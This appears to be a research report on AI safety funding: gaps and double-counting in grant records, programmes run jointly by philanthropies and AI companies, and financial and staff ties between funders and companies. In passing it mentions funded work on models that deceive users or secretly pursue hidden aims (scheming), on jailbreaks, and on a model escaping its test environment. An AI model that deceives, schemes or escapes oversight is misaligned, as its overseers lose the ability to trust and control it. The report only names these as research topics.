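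If A's grant has to last two years, the lab has only $2.8 million for this year and is $2.2 million short, so B has duplicated nothing. But if a third foundation also gives $400,000 that the lab may spend only on the project, one of the two project grants is a duplicate even though the lab is short of money overall. Comparing total income with the total budget would not reveal this duplication.

American non-profits report their yearly income and spending in public tax filings, which can help a little in identifying overlap. A large surplus might mean that funders have given too much, or that the organisation recorded a multi-year grant in the year it received the award. FAR.AI's $28.7 million could make it look overfunded in 2025 but leave it with an ordinary budget in 2026 and 2027.

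*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says the organisation planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. If the total funding was only slightly above $30 million, that single Coefficient grant made up over 90 per cent of it, and the other funders would mostly have been adding small amounts to a plan that Coefficient had made possible.

### Missing, moving and repeated grants

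Even a simple search for shared grantees can miss some, because the public grant lists have large gaps. On 1 November 2026, the list for Coefficient's main AI fund showed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. Manifund found that the list left out $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for the research laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

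Coefficient Giving has announced all three amounts itself. Together they come to more than $240 million, so including them would roughly double the listed total for the year. Anyone using the list to see what Coefficient had already funded would miss its largest AI safety grant.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the $160 million total, of which $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution also says Coefficient will be its only funder at first, which makes a duplicate grant unlikely for now.

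Two records of the same grant can also show different amounts. Coefficient announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years, while Epoch's page lists $22,732,096 in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. Epoch appears to have listed only one year's money. Someone compiling a database from both pages could count the grant twice.

Dates are unreliable too. Epoch's page seems to date a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, but Coefficient's list has the same amount under the title "General Support (2025)". A search for organisations with two grants in one year could therefore include or exclude Epoch depending on the source.

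Funders also change old entries. Within two weeks, the 2025 total for Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks fell from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient had redated some grants or moved them to another category. Coefficient also revised the amount of a July 2024 grant to FAR.AI more than a year later, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*.

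EA Funds recently added seven back-dated grants to its records for the Long-Term Future Fund, which raised the fund's recorded giving for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. These additions make the records more complete, but they also mean that the same check, run two weeks apart, may give different results.

The figures in SFF's lists can also be double-counted. FAR.AI's row in the 2025 results shows a total of $919,000, which already includes the $200,000 speculation grant and $719,000 matching pledge shown in the same row. When a speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, however, SFF counts only the speculation grant. The Center for AI Safety therefore kept $433,911, although its row shows a total of $289,000.

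SFF's figures are also recommendations, which don't always become payments. On 3 October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier. It had already paid a speculation grant to the person it had recommended.

Regranting, in which one recipient passes money on to others, makes the same dollars appear twice in grant records. FAR.AI runs a grants programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its page *Grantmaking*. One of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for research on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems. A database that includes both the $12 million and Tomlin's grant counts his money twice.

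Regranting can also make a project look less dependent on one funder than it is. If Coefficient funded a researcher directly and FAR.AI funded the same researcher through this programme, the records would show two funders, but all the money would come from Coefficient. Resolution's grant also includes a small regranting budget, so the problem will continue.

Organisations' names can also cause confusion. Resolution was previously called Sequent and has since merged with Timaeus, another research group, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). A search for only "Resolution" would miss Timaeus's own grants from Coefficient, SFF and donors on Manifund. Coefficient funded Berkeley's InterACT Lab through two recipients, giving $775,000 to the university and $59,400 to a charity that supports academic researchers, so a search for either recipient alone would find only part of the lab's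 funding.

Some grants are never made public. EA Funds' chart of payments shows 823 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $35.5 million, but its public database has only 700, worth $30.6 million. Privacy may explain part of the difference. In a report on a period ending in April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues said that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The fund paid out 327 grants in that period, so these requests covered about one in six.

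According to the same report, the fund referred two applications, worth $501,000, to other funders. Each referral may have prevented duplicate funding or given the other funder useful background on the project. But the report names neither the applicants nor the other funders, so outsiders can't tell what happened to the applications.

### Could software find duplicates?

No published analysis seems to measure how often AI-safety funders make duplicate grants. The closest is Trace, a public database that Manifund launched in August 2026. By 1 November it covered more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. It can show which funders support an organisation, but it doesn't include budgets.

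Trace also shares many of the faults in the lists it draws on, and Manifund warns that AI assigns most of Trace's cause labels and that some may be wrong. For funders that don't publish their grants, Trace relies partly on estimated totals. It puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $47 million since 2023 but itemises only 9 per cent of that. The rest isn't linked to any recipient, so a search of Trace would miss most of the overlap between that fund and the others. The AI Safety Fund isn't among Trace's listed sources, although some of its grants may appear through recipients' own disclosures.

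In 2013, Harold Garner and two colleagues reported in *Nature* on their search for duplicate grants in biomedical research. Their software searched hundreds of thousands of summaries of American research grants for similar wording, and people then read the closest matches. The researchers estimated that tens of millions of dollars might have gone to projects that already had at least some funding for the same work.

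Similar wording was only a starting point for investigation there, as it would be in AI safety. Two grants with similar wording may pay for successive stages of one project, or for different experiments with the same background section. An agency may also have known about the other award and reduced its own to avoid paying twice. To rule out these possibilities, an investigator would need the full applications and the final budgets.

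The method would work badly on AI-safety grant lists because their descriptions are so short. Every purpose in SFF's 2025 list begins with "General support", so software would find a match between almost any two grants. Biomedical summaries usually describe a particular experiment, but many AI-safety grants help to run a whole organisation, so even two identical descriptions would not show which funder paid for which part of it.

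Comparing the full applications would give the software more information, and funders already exchange some of these. But applicants often send the same text to several funders, and platforms such as Lightcone Commons encourage this by importing applications from elsewhere. Most of the matches would come from honest applicants reusing their own text.

A small audit of budgets would be more useful. Coefficient and SFF could choose 20 organisations that both support, ask each for its budget and a list of its other grants, and check whether total funding for any period or project exceeded its cost. With the organisations' permission, they could publish the total without naming anyone. For GovAI, the audit would need only its budget for the period and the terms of two grants, which the two funders probably already have between them.

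## Research programmes funded jointly by philanthropies and AI companies

Philanthropies and AI companies have started several joint research programmes since 2023. The funders publish calls for proposals describing the research they want, which are better evidence of who chose a project's subject than grant lists, which usually show only who paid. The AI Safety Fund is the most useful of these programmes for judging whether philanthropies set priorities with the Frontier Model Forum, because the Forum's founding companies helped to create the fund and the Forum now manages it.

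### How the AI Safety Fund began

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic partners: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), a copy of the joint announcement, the fund would mainly support new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities and to "red team" them, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses.

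The companies also described the fund as one way to keep a promise they had made at the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. They therefore had a reason to pay for this research even if no foundation joined them.

OpenAI noted in a footnote to the announcement that Packard intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money. The Frontier Model Forum's copy omits this footnote. Someone may have removed it once Packard had committed, or it may have been lost in copying, since the Forum's copy also misspells Schmidt's name. The Forum has since listed Packard among the fund's supporters, so the foundation probably did pay. The companies had announced what the money was for before Packard formally agreed to give any, though Packard may have discussed the subject with them beforehand.

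The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation seems to have thought of the fund as mainly the companies' project. In *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions*, it called the fund "a joint effort between Google, Microsoft, Philanthropic, and Open AI", where "Philanthropic" is presumably a slip for Anthropic.

OpenAI's copy also mentions that the partners expected other funders to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million but names only the original eight supporters, with Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt himself. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024, are not among them. The report doesn't give separate totals for companies and philanthropies, so the philanthropies could have paid a tenth of the $12 million or more than half.

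### Meridian's two rounds of grants

The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people experienced in grantmaking. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian promised to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies and expected an advisory board to guide the fund's "strategy and priorities". The companies had described a board for the Forum itself in almost the same words, so Meridian may have misread that description.

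Company experts could formally advise on the grants. The philanthropies' staff may have been able to as well, if they were among the committee members "experienced in grantmaking", but the Forum's announcements don't name the members.

The companies had promised an open call within a few months of the launch, but Meridian began with researchers it had invited. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024, these researchers would develop evaluations, red-teaming methods and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Twelve recipients shared $4 million. One of them, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial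 weapon.

Open calls followed in November and December 2024, more than a year after the launch. In the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, Meridian asked for, among other subjects, tests of whether language models could help people obtain dangerous viruses and ways to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that clever prompting could not recover it. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) invited studies of whether models can find and exploit new security flaws and how much they help human attackers and defenders. Meridian planned to fund eight to ten projects across the two subjects, at $350,000 to $600,000 each.

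The AI Safety Fund's agents *RFP* (2024) offered up to $500,000 per project for research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and on ways to tell whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI system. In all three calls, applicants had to finish their research within a year.

### The Forum takes over

Researchers had sent in over 100 proposals by the end of January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. In November, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, including SecureBio and Nemesys Insights for a second time.

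Meridian may have done much of the selection, since it had almost five months between the last deadline and its June announcement, long enough to review 100 proposals. However, the Frontier Model Forum reports that it made the awards, and all six members of its board work for its member companies. The Forum previously stated on its *AI Safety Fund* page that Meridian administered the fund "independently". The fund has had no outside administrator since June 2025.

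An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website describes as advantages the Forum's close connection to AI developers and its ability to "align research investments with emerging AI safety priorities". If the copy is accurate, the fund's managers expected and welcomed the Forum's influence on what the fund paid for.

There can't be much money left to influence by now. Subtracting the two rounds from $12 million leaves at most $2.8 million, before any administrative costs. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, wrote in the same annual report that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through the fund, which would leave less than $2 million. According to the Forum's current *AI Safety Fund* page, the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but the page gives no examples. Manifund had found no new grantees by 1 November 2026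 and thinks the fund is winding down.

### Did the Forum choose the topics?

The Forum organises its work into workstreams, groups that develop safety practices for the member companies. The fund's calls closely match some of these workstreams.

| Subject of the call | Examples of what applicants could study | Nearest Forum workstream |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Whether models help people plan or hide work on biological weapons | AI-Bio |
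| Cybersecurity | Whether models can automate complicated attacks | AI-Cyber |
| AI agents | How to identify agents, detect tampering and supervise them | AI Security, in part |
| Synthetic media | Whether watermarks survive attempts to remove them | None |

Some of the dates are also close. The Frontier Model Forum released a paper on AI for cyber defence four days after Meridian opened the cybersecurity call, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. A paper classifying biological safety tests followed a month later.

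The match is good evidence that the fund and the Forum cared about the same risks, but it doesn't show who influenced whom, because many other people were working on those risks. The biosecurity call's reading list includes papers from the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Philanthropies had also taken up the subject without the Forum's help. For example, Open Philanthropy gave a grant for SecureBio's dashboard of biological capabilities. The match is also incomplete. The Forum had a workstream on frontier AI frameworks, the companies' written plans for managing severe risks, but the fund issued no separate call on them. By 2026 the Forum had added a workstream on nuclear risks, which the fund has never covered in an open call.

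The philanthropies' other spending is a better test of whether they took their priorities from the Forum. If Schmidt Sciences had, its own calls would probably resemble the workstreams. In 2026 it held three, on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) and the safety of systems with many agents. None closely matches a workstream. Tallinn's stated priorities differ even more from the workstreams. According to Manifund, they include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. These would restrict companies like the Forum's members, so Tallinn is unlikely to have got them from the Forum.

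The documents show only that four philanthropic partners put money into a programme whose subject suited the Forum's companies, and that company experts advised on it. They contain no sign that the partners aligned the rest of their giving with the Forum's work. The advisory committee's minutes or the partners' grant agreements could show whether the philanthropies helped choose the subjects of the calls.

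The evidence of joint planning is clearer for one experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) reports that the Forum agreed to fund a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Volunteers without laboratory experience would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, half of them using a leading AI model and the other half using only the internet. Comparing the groups would show whether the model helps novices do work that normally needs an expert. The two organisations could hardly fund the study together without agreeing on what it should test, so Sentinel Bio chose the research question with the Forum, or at least accepted one that the Forum proposed.

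### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft, AISTOF and an Australian government institute joined later, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase.

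According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, people at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute assessed all of them and shortlisted 101, and the shortlisted applicants worked with its staff to improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" then assessed the full proposals, and 60 were funded, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

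The institute clearly runs the selection, but its announcement doesn't name the reviewers or the people who wrote the research agenda. A scientist at Anthropic or OpenAI would be an obvious person to consult on the selection or the agenda. The announcement also omits how much Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft gave, and whether they gave anything besides cash. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, so part of their support may well have been computing time. Free computing can be as useful as money to a researcher who needs to train models, though it may also tie the project to one supplier.

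The funded projects are much more varied than those of the AI Safety Fund. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how incentives and rules could help control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checking part should have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims.

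This range of topics makes it unlikely that the companies dictated them to suit their own products. Some of the research could still help the companies commercially. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the results of training easier to predict, and will test whether a change to a model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

### Joint calls with a single company

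In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders jointly issued a call for research on multi-agent safety. This is the clearest case of a philanthropy and an AI company choosing a priority together, although the Forum had no announced role in it.

Applicants could request up to $300,000 in the lower tier, or between $300,000 and $1 million in the upper tier, for one to two years of work. The programme's maximum of $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000. Manifund attributes the $10 million figure to Google DeepMind's announcement and doesn't break it down by funder. The five funders had planned to make decisions in the autumn but had announced no awards by 1 November.

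It is also unclear how the five funders are dividing up the selection. Schmidt Sciences listed the call on its own portal, so it may have handled the applications, but that wouldn't show who reads and scores them. If the funders score proposals together, Google DeepMind's staff have a say in what Schmidt Sciences pays for. If each funder picks its own projects from the same pool, the company may influence the philanthropy's spending only through the choice of subject.

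In an earlier joint programme, Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in December 2023 for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI broke up its own Superalignment team in May 2024. A philanthropy that shares a research agenda with one company risks that company losing interest in that agenda.

Schmidt or his foundation has supported all four of these programmes, including the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in 2025, is not a named backer of any of them. The programmes are also small by its standards. The AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call total $22 million, about 6 per cent of the $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. Joint programmes with companies therefore tend to be funded by a few philanthropies rather than by the field as a whole.

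### A prize for inspecting rivals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to influence companies' priorities rather than sharing them. It has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies. In these "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections, experts from one company would help check another's security. They would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as a model escaping the closed environment where its developers test it.

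Tallinn will give at least $5 million to the prize and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If nobody else contributes, the prize is worth $5 million. If others give $4 million, Tallinn adds $2 million and the prize reaches $11 million. It reaches $20 million if others give $10 million, because Tallinn then gives $10 million in total.

The prize has no deadline or formal application, and anyone planning an inspection can ask SFF in advance whether it would qualify. SFF will also consider grants to help set inspections up. These grants could matter more than the prize, because a frontier AI company is unlikely to let a rival's staff in for a few million dollars. The harder problem is protecting trade secrets while letting inspectors see enough to be useful, and someone has to be paid to work that out before an inspection can take place.

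### Who decides, who pays and who sees the results

The table compares the current programmes. "Unclear" means that the announcements and the summary by Manifund used here don't settle the question.

| Programme | Who sets topics | Who chooses recipients | Who pays | Who sees results first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Founding companies and partners announced the focus; Meridian issued the calls | Meridian in 2024, the Forum in 2025 | Four companies and four philanthropic partners | Unclear; the fund planned to publish them |
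| Laboratory study | The Forum and Sentinel Bio | The Forum and Sentinel Bio | The Forum and Sentinel Bio | An independent board of biosafety and security experts |
| Alignment Project | Unclear; UK AISI runs the programme | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | Governments, philanthropies and companies | Unclear |
| Multi-agent call | The five funders | Unclear | The five funders, in unknown shares | Unclear; no awards announced |
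| Inspection prize | SFF | SFF | Tallinn and any matching funders | Unclear |

The last column matters because a company that reads a damaging result early can fix the problem, prepare a defence or press for a delay. Meridian said that research outcomes from the AI Safety Fund would be public, and in the later calls it favoured open licences unless openness would cause harm. Applicants also had to confirm that they could sign a standard grant agreement, which would probably contain any right to see results early.

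There can be good reasons to withhold results. A guide to testing for bioweapons knowledge could help someone who wants to make such weapons, and Nemesys Insights' bacterial prompts were still awaiting a safety review when the Forum described them in its annual report. For the laboratory study, an outside board will decide whether and when to release the results. This keeps the decision away from the companies as long as they don't choose the board's members, whom the Forum did not name in its announcement.

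### Can the companies steer the research?

A company that helps pay for safety research has an interest in the outcome. It might prefer studies that make its products look safe, or that do its own testing at lower cost. Philanthropies that join it could be giving money and credibility to a research agenda that suits the company.

Meridian anticipated part of this objection. In all three calls it told applicants that the fund was independent of its funders and that "critical views" of those funders would not rule anyone out. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy and published its criteria for judging proposals, which included plans for review by other researchers.

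The grants suggest that the promise to critics had some substance. The biosecurity call recommended a paper by Apollo Research on how language models can deceive their users, and Apollo later won a grant to build monitors for scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its users don't share. This is some evidence that the funders tolerate criticism, but it isn't a hard test, because companies want to know about faults in their models and can more easily welcome a paper about those than one about their managers' behaviour.

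A company doesn't need to reject critics if the call for proposals already leaves out the questions it would rather avoid. The AI Safety Fund supported technical research, so a study of whether companies keep their safety promises would have fallen outside its scope. Meridian also restricted the first round, and the later calls on cybersecurity and agents, to models that companies had already deployed. This may be because outside researchers can rarely test anything else, but the four companies paying for the fund could have given grantees access to unreleased models, where a warning would be most useful.

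The safeguards also depended heavily on Meridian. Applicants wrote their proposals in the winter of 2024–25 for a fund with an outside manager, and by the time they heard back, an industry body was running it. The Forum has not said in its announcements whether the clause on critical views still applies. The Alignment Project is sturdier in this respect, because a government institute runs it and would presumably survive the loss of any one backer. Losing OpenAI would still cost it a fifth of its money, which gives the company some influence even if nobody ever mentions it. (Governments have their own reasons for bringing funders together.)

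A philanthropy might reasonably accept a subject that isn't its first choice if its gift brings in company money. Suppose a foundation thinks that $1 spent on a joint programme does as much good as 80 cents spent on its favourite projects. If its $1 million persuades companies to add another $1 million, the $2 million does as much good as $1.6 million spent on those projects, so joining is clearly worthwhile. If the companies would have paid the same amount anyway, the foundation has given up $200,000 of value. It breaks even if its gift attracts an extra $250,000 from the companies.

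The companies behind the AI Safety Fund had already promised the White House to help outsiders test their systems, so they would probably have spent some of this money without the foundations. The foundations may have gained in other ways, for example by making it easier for Meridian to insist on independence. But nothing public shows what the foundations asked for in return.

The companies seem to influence the subjects of joint research, mostly openly. There is much less evidence that they have blocked particular researchers or suppressed results, though a blocked proposal would leave no public trace. A philanthropy that wants research on the companies themselves should fund it separately. Astralis already refuses all company money. Other ties between funders and companies, such as shareholdings and staff moves, may matter more than these fairly small programmes.

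### What the Forum shares among companies

The Frontier Model Forum also runs an information exchange, but its philanthropic partners don't appear to take part. The Forum restricts the exchange to its members, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Under the agreement, made in March 2025, member companies can tell each other about three kinds of risk: weaknesses in AI models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety rules); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

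None of these categories includes grant applications, funding plans or opinions of researchers. Schmidt Sciences may help pay for the AI Safety Fund, but that doesn't entitle it to see a list of jailbreaks, and a company doesn't learn Schmidt Sciences' funding plans by reporting one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the exchange to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Lawyers had to make sure that the arrangement protected trade secrets and complied with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. The Forum plans to extend the exchange, starting with other frontier AI companies. It may later add channels for governments and "relevant stakeholders", which could in principle include funders, though the Forum doesn't mention them.

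In its three calls, Meridian told researchers that it might show particularly strong applications to other philanthropists, and asked each applicant for permission. Coefficient and other funders describe the same kind of sharing on their forms. This sharing would let a foundation fund a good proposal that the AI Safety Fund couldn't afford, though the Forum has not reported whether that happened.

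The Frontier Model Forum's staff manage both the exchange and the fund, so they could still combine the two kinds of information. In the same update, the Forum called the exchange important to its work on advancing the science of AI safety, which also includes the fund. Its example was a set of resources for handling dangerous prompts, not a grant. But if several companies reported the same weakness, the staff could well decide that it was an "urgent bottleneck" and spend some of the remaining money on it. That might be a very good use of the money, but the philanthropies that helped to supply it would have to trust the Forum's judgement, because they couldn't see the reports behind the decision.

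## Financial and staff ties between philanthropies and AI companies

Funders and AI companies can influence one another without running a programme together, because some of the same people invest in the companies, work for them and give money away. For example, a grantmaker who used to work at OpenAI has a tie to the company. If she assesses a proposal to study OpenAI's safety record, that tie gives her an opportunity to favour her old employer. To show that she did, someone would need evidence of what she would have decided without the tie, such as the score an unconnected colleague gave the same proposal. Disclosures are good evidence of ties, and often of opportunities, but they rarely include such a comparison.

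### The grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) and Good Ventures announced that Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy made this proposal after OpenAI asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

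OpenAI could also have influenced Open Philanthropy. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties but didn't describe any steps it had taken to limit the conflicts of interest. It had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the companies most worth getting close to "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", but didn't say whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

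Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the money mattered too little to OpenAI to explain why it gave up a board seat. He thought OpenAI was getting "mutual validation", since a respected safety funder was now publicly on its side. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy agreed that OpenAI had plenty of other money, and cited this as a reason to be comfortable with the size of the grant. But because OpenAI had that other money, Karnofsky would have gained little leverage by threatening to withdraw the grant.

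In a later online discussion, one commenter gave a less calculating explanation, recalling that Sam Altman, then a leader of OpenAI and now its chief executive, had been relaxed about the board seat because young organisations routinely offer seats to large backers. The commenter also said it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it doesn't seem to have published an answer.

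The personal ties continued after the grant ended. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

### Early investors in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. The other investors it named included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The people or organisations behind four of today's AI safety funders therefore invested in this round, though the announcement doesn't show whether they still own shares.

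Moskovitz's holding is the best documented. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he invested in the $124 million round, which his wife, Cari Tuna, said was "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". Early in 2025 the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna said this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, since the 2017 money was a grant.

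Forbes India valued the Anthropic stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. If that estimate used the company's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake would have been worth roughly $4 billion when Anthropic listed its shares a year later at $1.5 trillion, before accounting for dilution from later fundraising. The couple can no longer get richer from the stake, but the money available for their giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. A law that halved that value could cost their philanthropy about $2 billion, which might matter even to a grantmaker who cares only about doing good.

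Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he was ambivalent about Anthropic: it was good to have a company focused on safety, but starting another AI developer was also a form of proliferation. Investors often express such doubts while keeping their shares, so his grants are better evidence of how he weighs the benefit against the risk. The restrictions on AI development that he supports could make Anthropic less valuable. If he still holds his stake, his giving runs against his financial interest, which is a good reason not to infer a funder's decisions from its investments.

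He could still be biased in a subtler way. An investor who believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals may favour rules that Anthropic can meet easily and others can't. He might sincerely support the same rules even if he owned no shares, so the grant records can't show whether his investment influenced him.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that ultimately controls OpenAI and is also a major shareholder in it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion, and would appoint the company's directors.

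At that valuation, a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion it plans to commit across all its programmes in a year. The Foundation therefore has a far larger financial reason to avoid harming OpenAI than an ordinary donor has. A single research grant is very unlikely to move the company's value that much, and a catastrophe involving OpenAI's models would cost the Foundation more than a critical report would. Its shareholding gives it good reason to want OpenAI's systems to be safe, but less reason to pay for research arguing that OpenAI should build them more slowly.

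The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved from the company to run the Foundation's AI resilience programme. He knows the company's systems and people well, which should help him choose useful model safety research but could also make him slow to see the company's faults. In August 2026 the Foundation called his team "still small", and in the autumn it was recruiting a programme officer for AI model safety. Until that person arrives, a few people probably make most of the decisions about which model safety work to support.

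Outsiders can't yet check those judgements. In June the Foundation promised to share its resilience grants "publicly soon", but according to Manifund, it had not published a list by 1 November. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion target counts grants the Foundation has approved, whether or not it has paid them, so it could meet the target with much of the money still unpaid.

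Once the list appears, any grants to people who have publicly embarrassed OpenAI will be the most informative entries. Several such grants would suggest that the Foundation's staff can act independently of the company. If there are none, it will matter how many such people asked for money and how many the Foundation rejected. It would also help to know whether staff who came from OpenAI still own shares in it.

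The Foundation has no application process for AI safety funding, so researchers have to reach its staff through people they already know. The leader of a project that tests wastewater and nasal swabs for engineered outbreaks has said that he discussed a collaboration with Yo, an OpenAI employee, who introduced him to Zaremba. Yo and Zaremba both later left OpenAI for the Foundation, where the conversations continued. There was nothing improper in this, and early detection of outbreaks is an obvious subject for a biosecurity programme, but a group without a contact at OpenAI would have found it harder to have those conversations.

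### Grantmakers who change jobs and share advisers

Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences and directed its AI institute until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. Two of Schmidt Sciences' calls for proposals, on trustworthy AI and interpretability, had closed in May, so he may have known who had applied and perhaps which proposals looked strong. He could also recognise those applicants if they approached the foundation.

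Belinsky's move may have affected Schmidt Sciences more than the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt Sciences planned to announce decisions on both calls in the summer, but Manifund found no awards by 1 November and no named successor to Belinsky. The vacancy could have caused the delay, although foundations often miss deadlines for more ordinary reasons. If it did, the OpenAI Foundation slowed another funder's grants by hiring one of its staff. Because the field has so few experienced grantmakers, staff moves may cause such delays more often than they lead to secret favours for former colleagues.

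Funders also share advisers. The five-person advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI includes JueYan Zhang of AISTOF and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI for years at Open Philanthropy. Another member, Percy Liang of Stanford, built Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills, with Open Philanthropy's support. A fourth, Yonadav Shavit, has worked at OpenAI and appears to be the "Yo" who joined the OpenAI Foundation. The fifth, Mark Greaves, is from Schmidt Sciences itself.

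An adviser in Zhang's position could stop Schmidt Sciences from paying for something AISTOF had already funded, or persuade it to reject an applicant AISTOF had rejected. There is no public record of Zhang doing either. If board members only comment on broad research questions once a year, the board may have almost no effect on which applicants get money.

### Donors who made their money at AI companies

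Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reported that the company's pledge will go into a new public benefit fund.

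At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, 5 per cent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion. That is about 75 times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, but very little of it may go to AI safety. In a purely hypothetical case where the fund spent 5 per cent of its value each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive $375 million a year, about as much as Coefficient committed in 2025. The amount could be close to zero if the share price were lower or the fund preferred other causes.

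The co-founders' pledge is harder to value without knowing how much of the company they own. At the listing price, they would give away $12 billion for every 1 per cent they together hold.

Other estimates of the coming money measure different things. In September, before Anthropic's listing, The Next Web put it at about $40 billion a year and noted that this depended on two AI companies going public. One adviser to wealthy donors expects more than $37 billion, apparently in total. His work gives him a reason to expect a large sum, though Anthropic's listing price makes his figure look modest. Neither number is an estimate of giving to AI safety.

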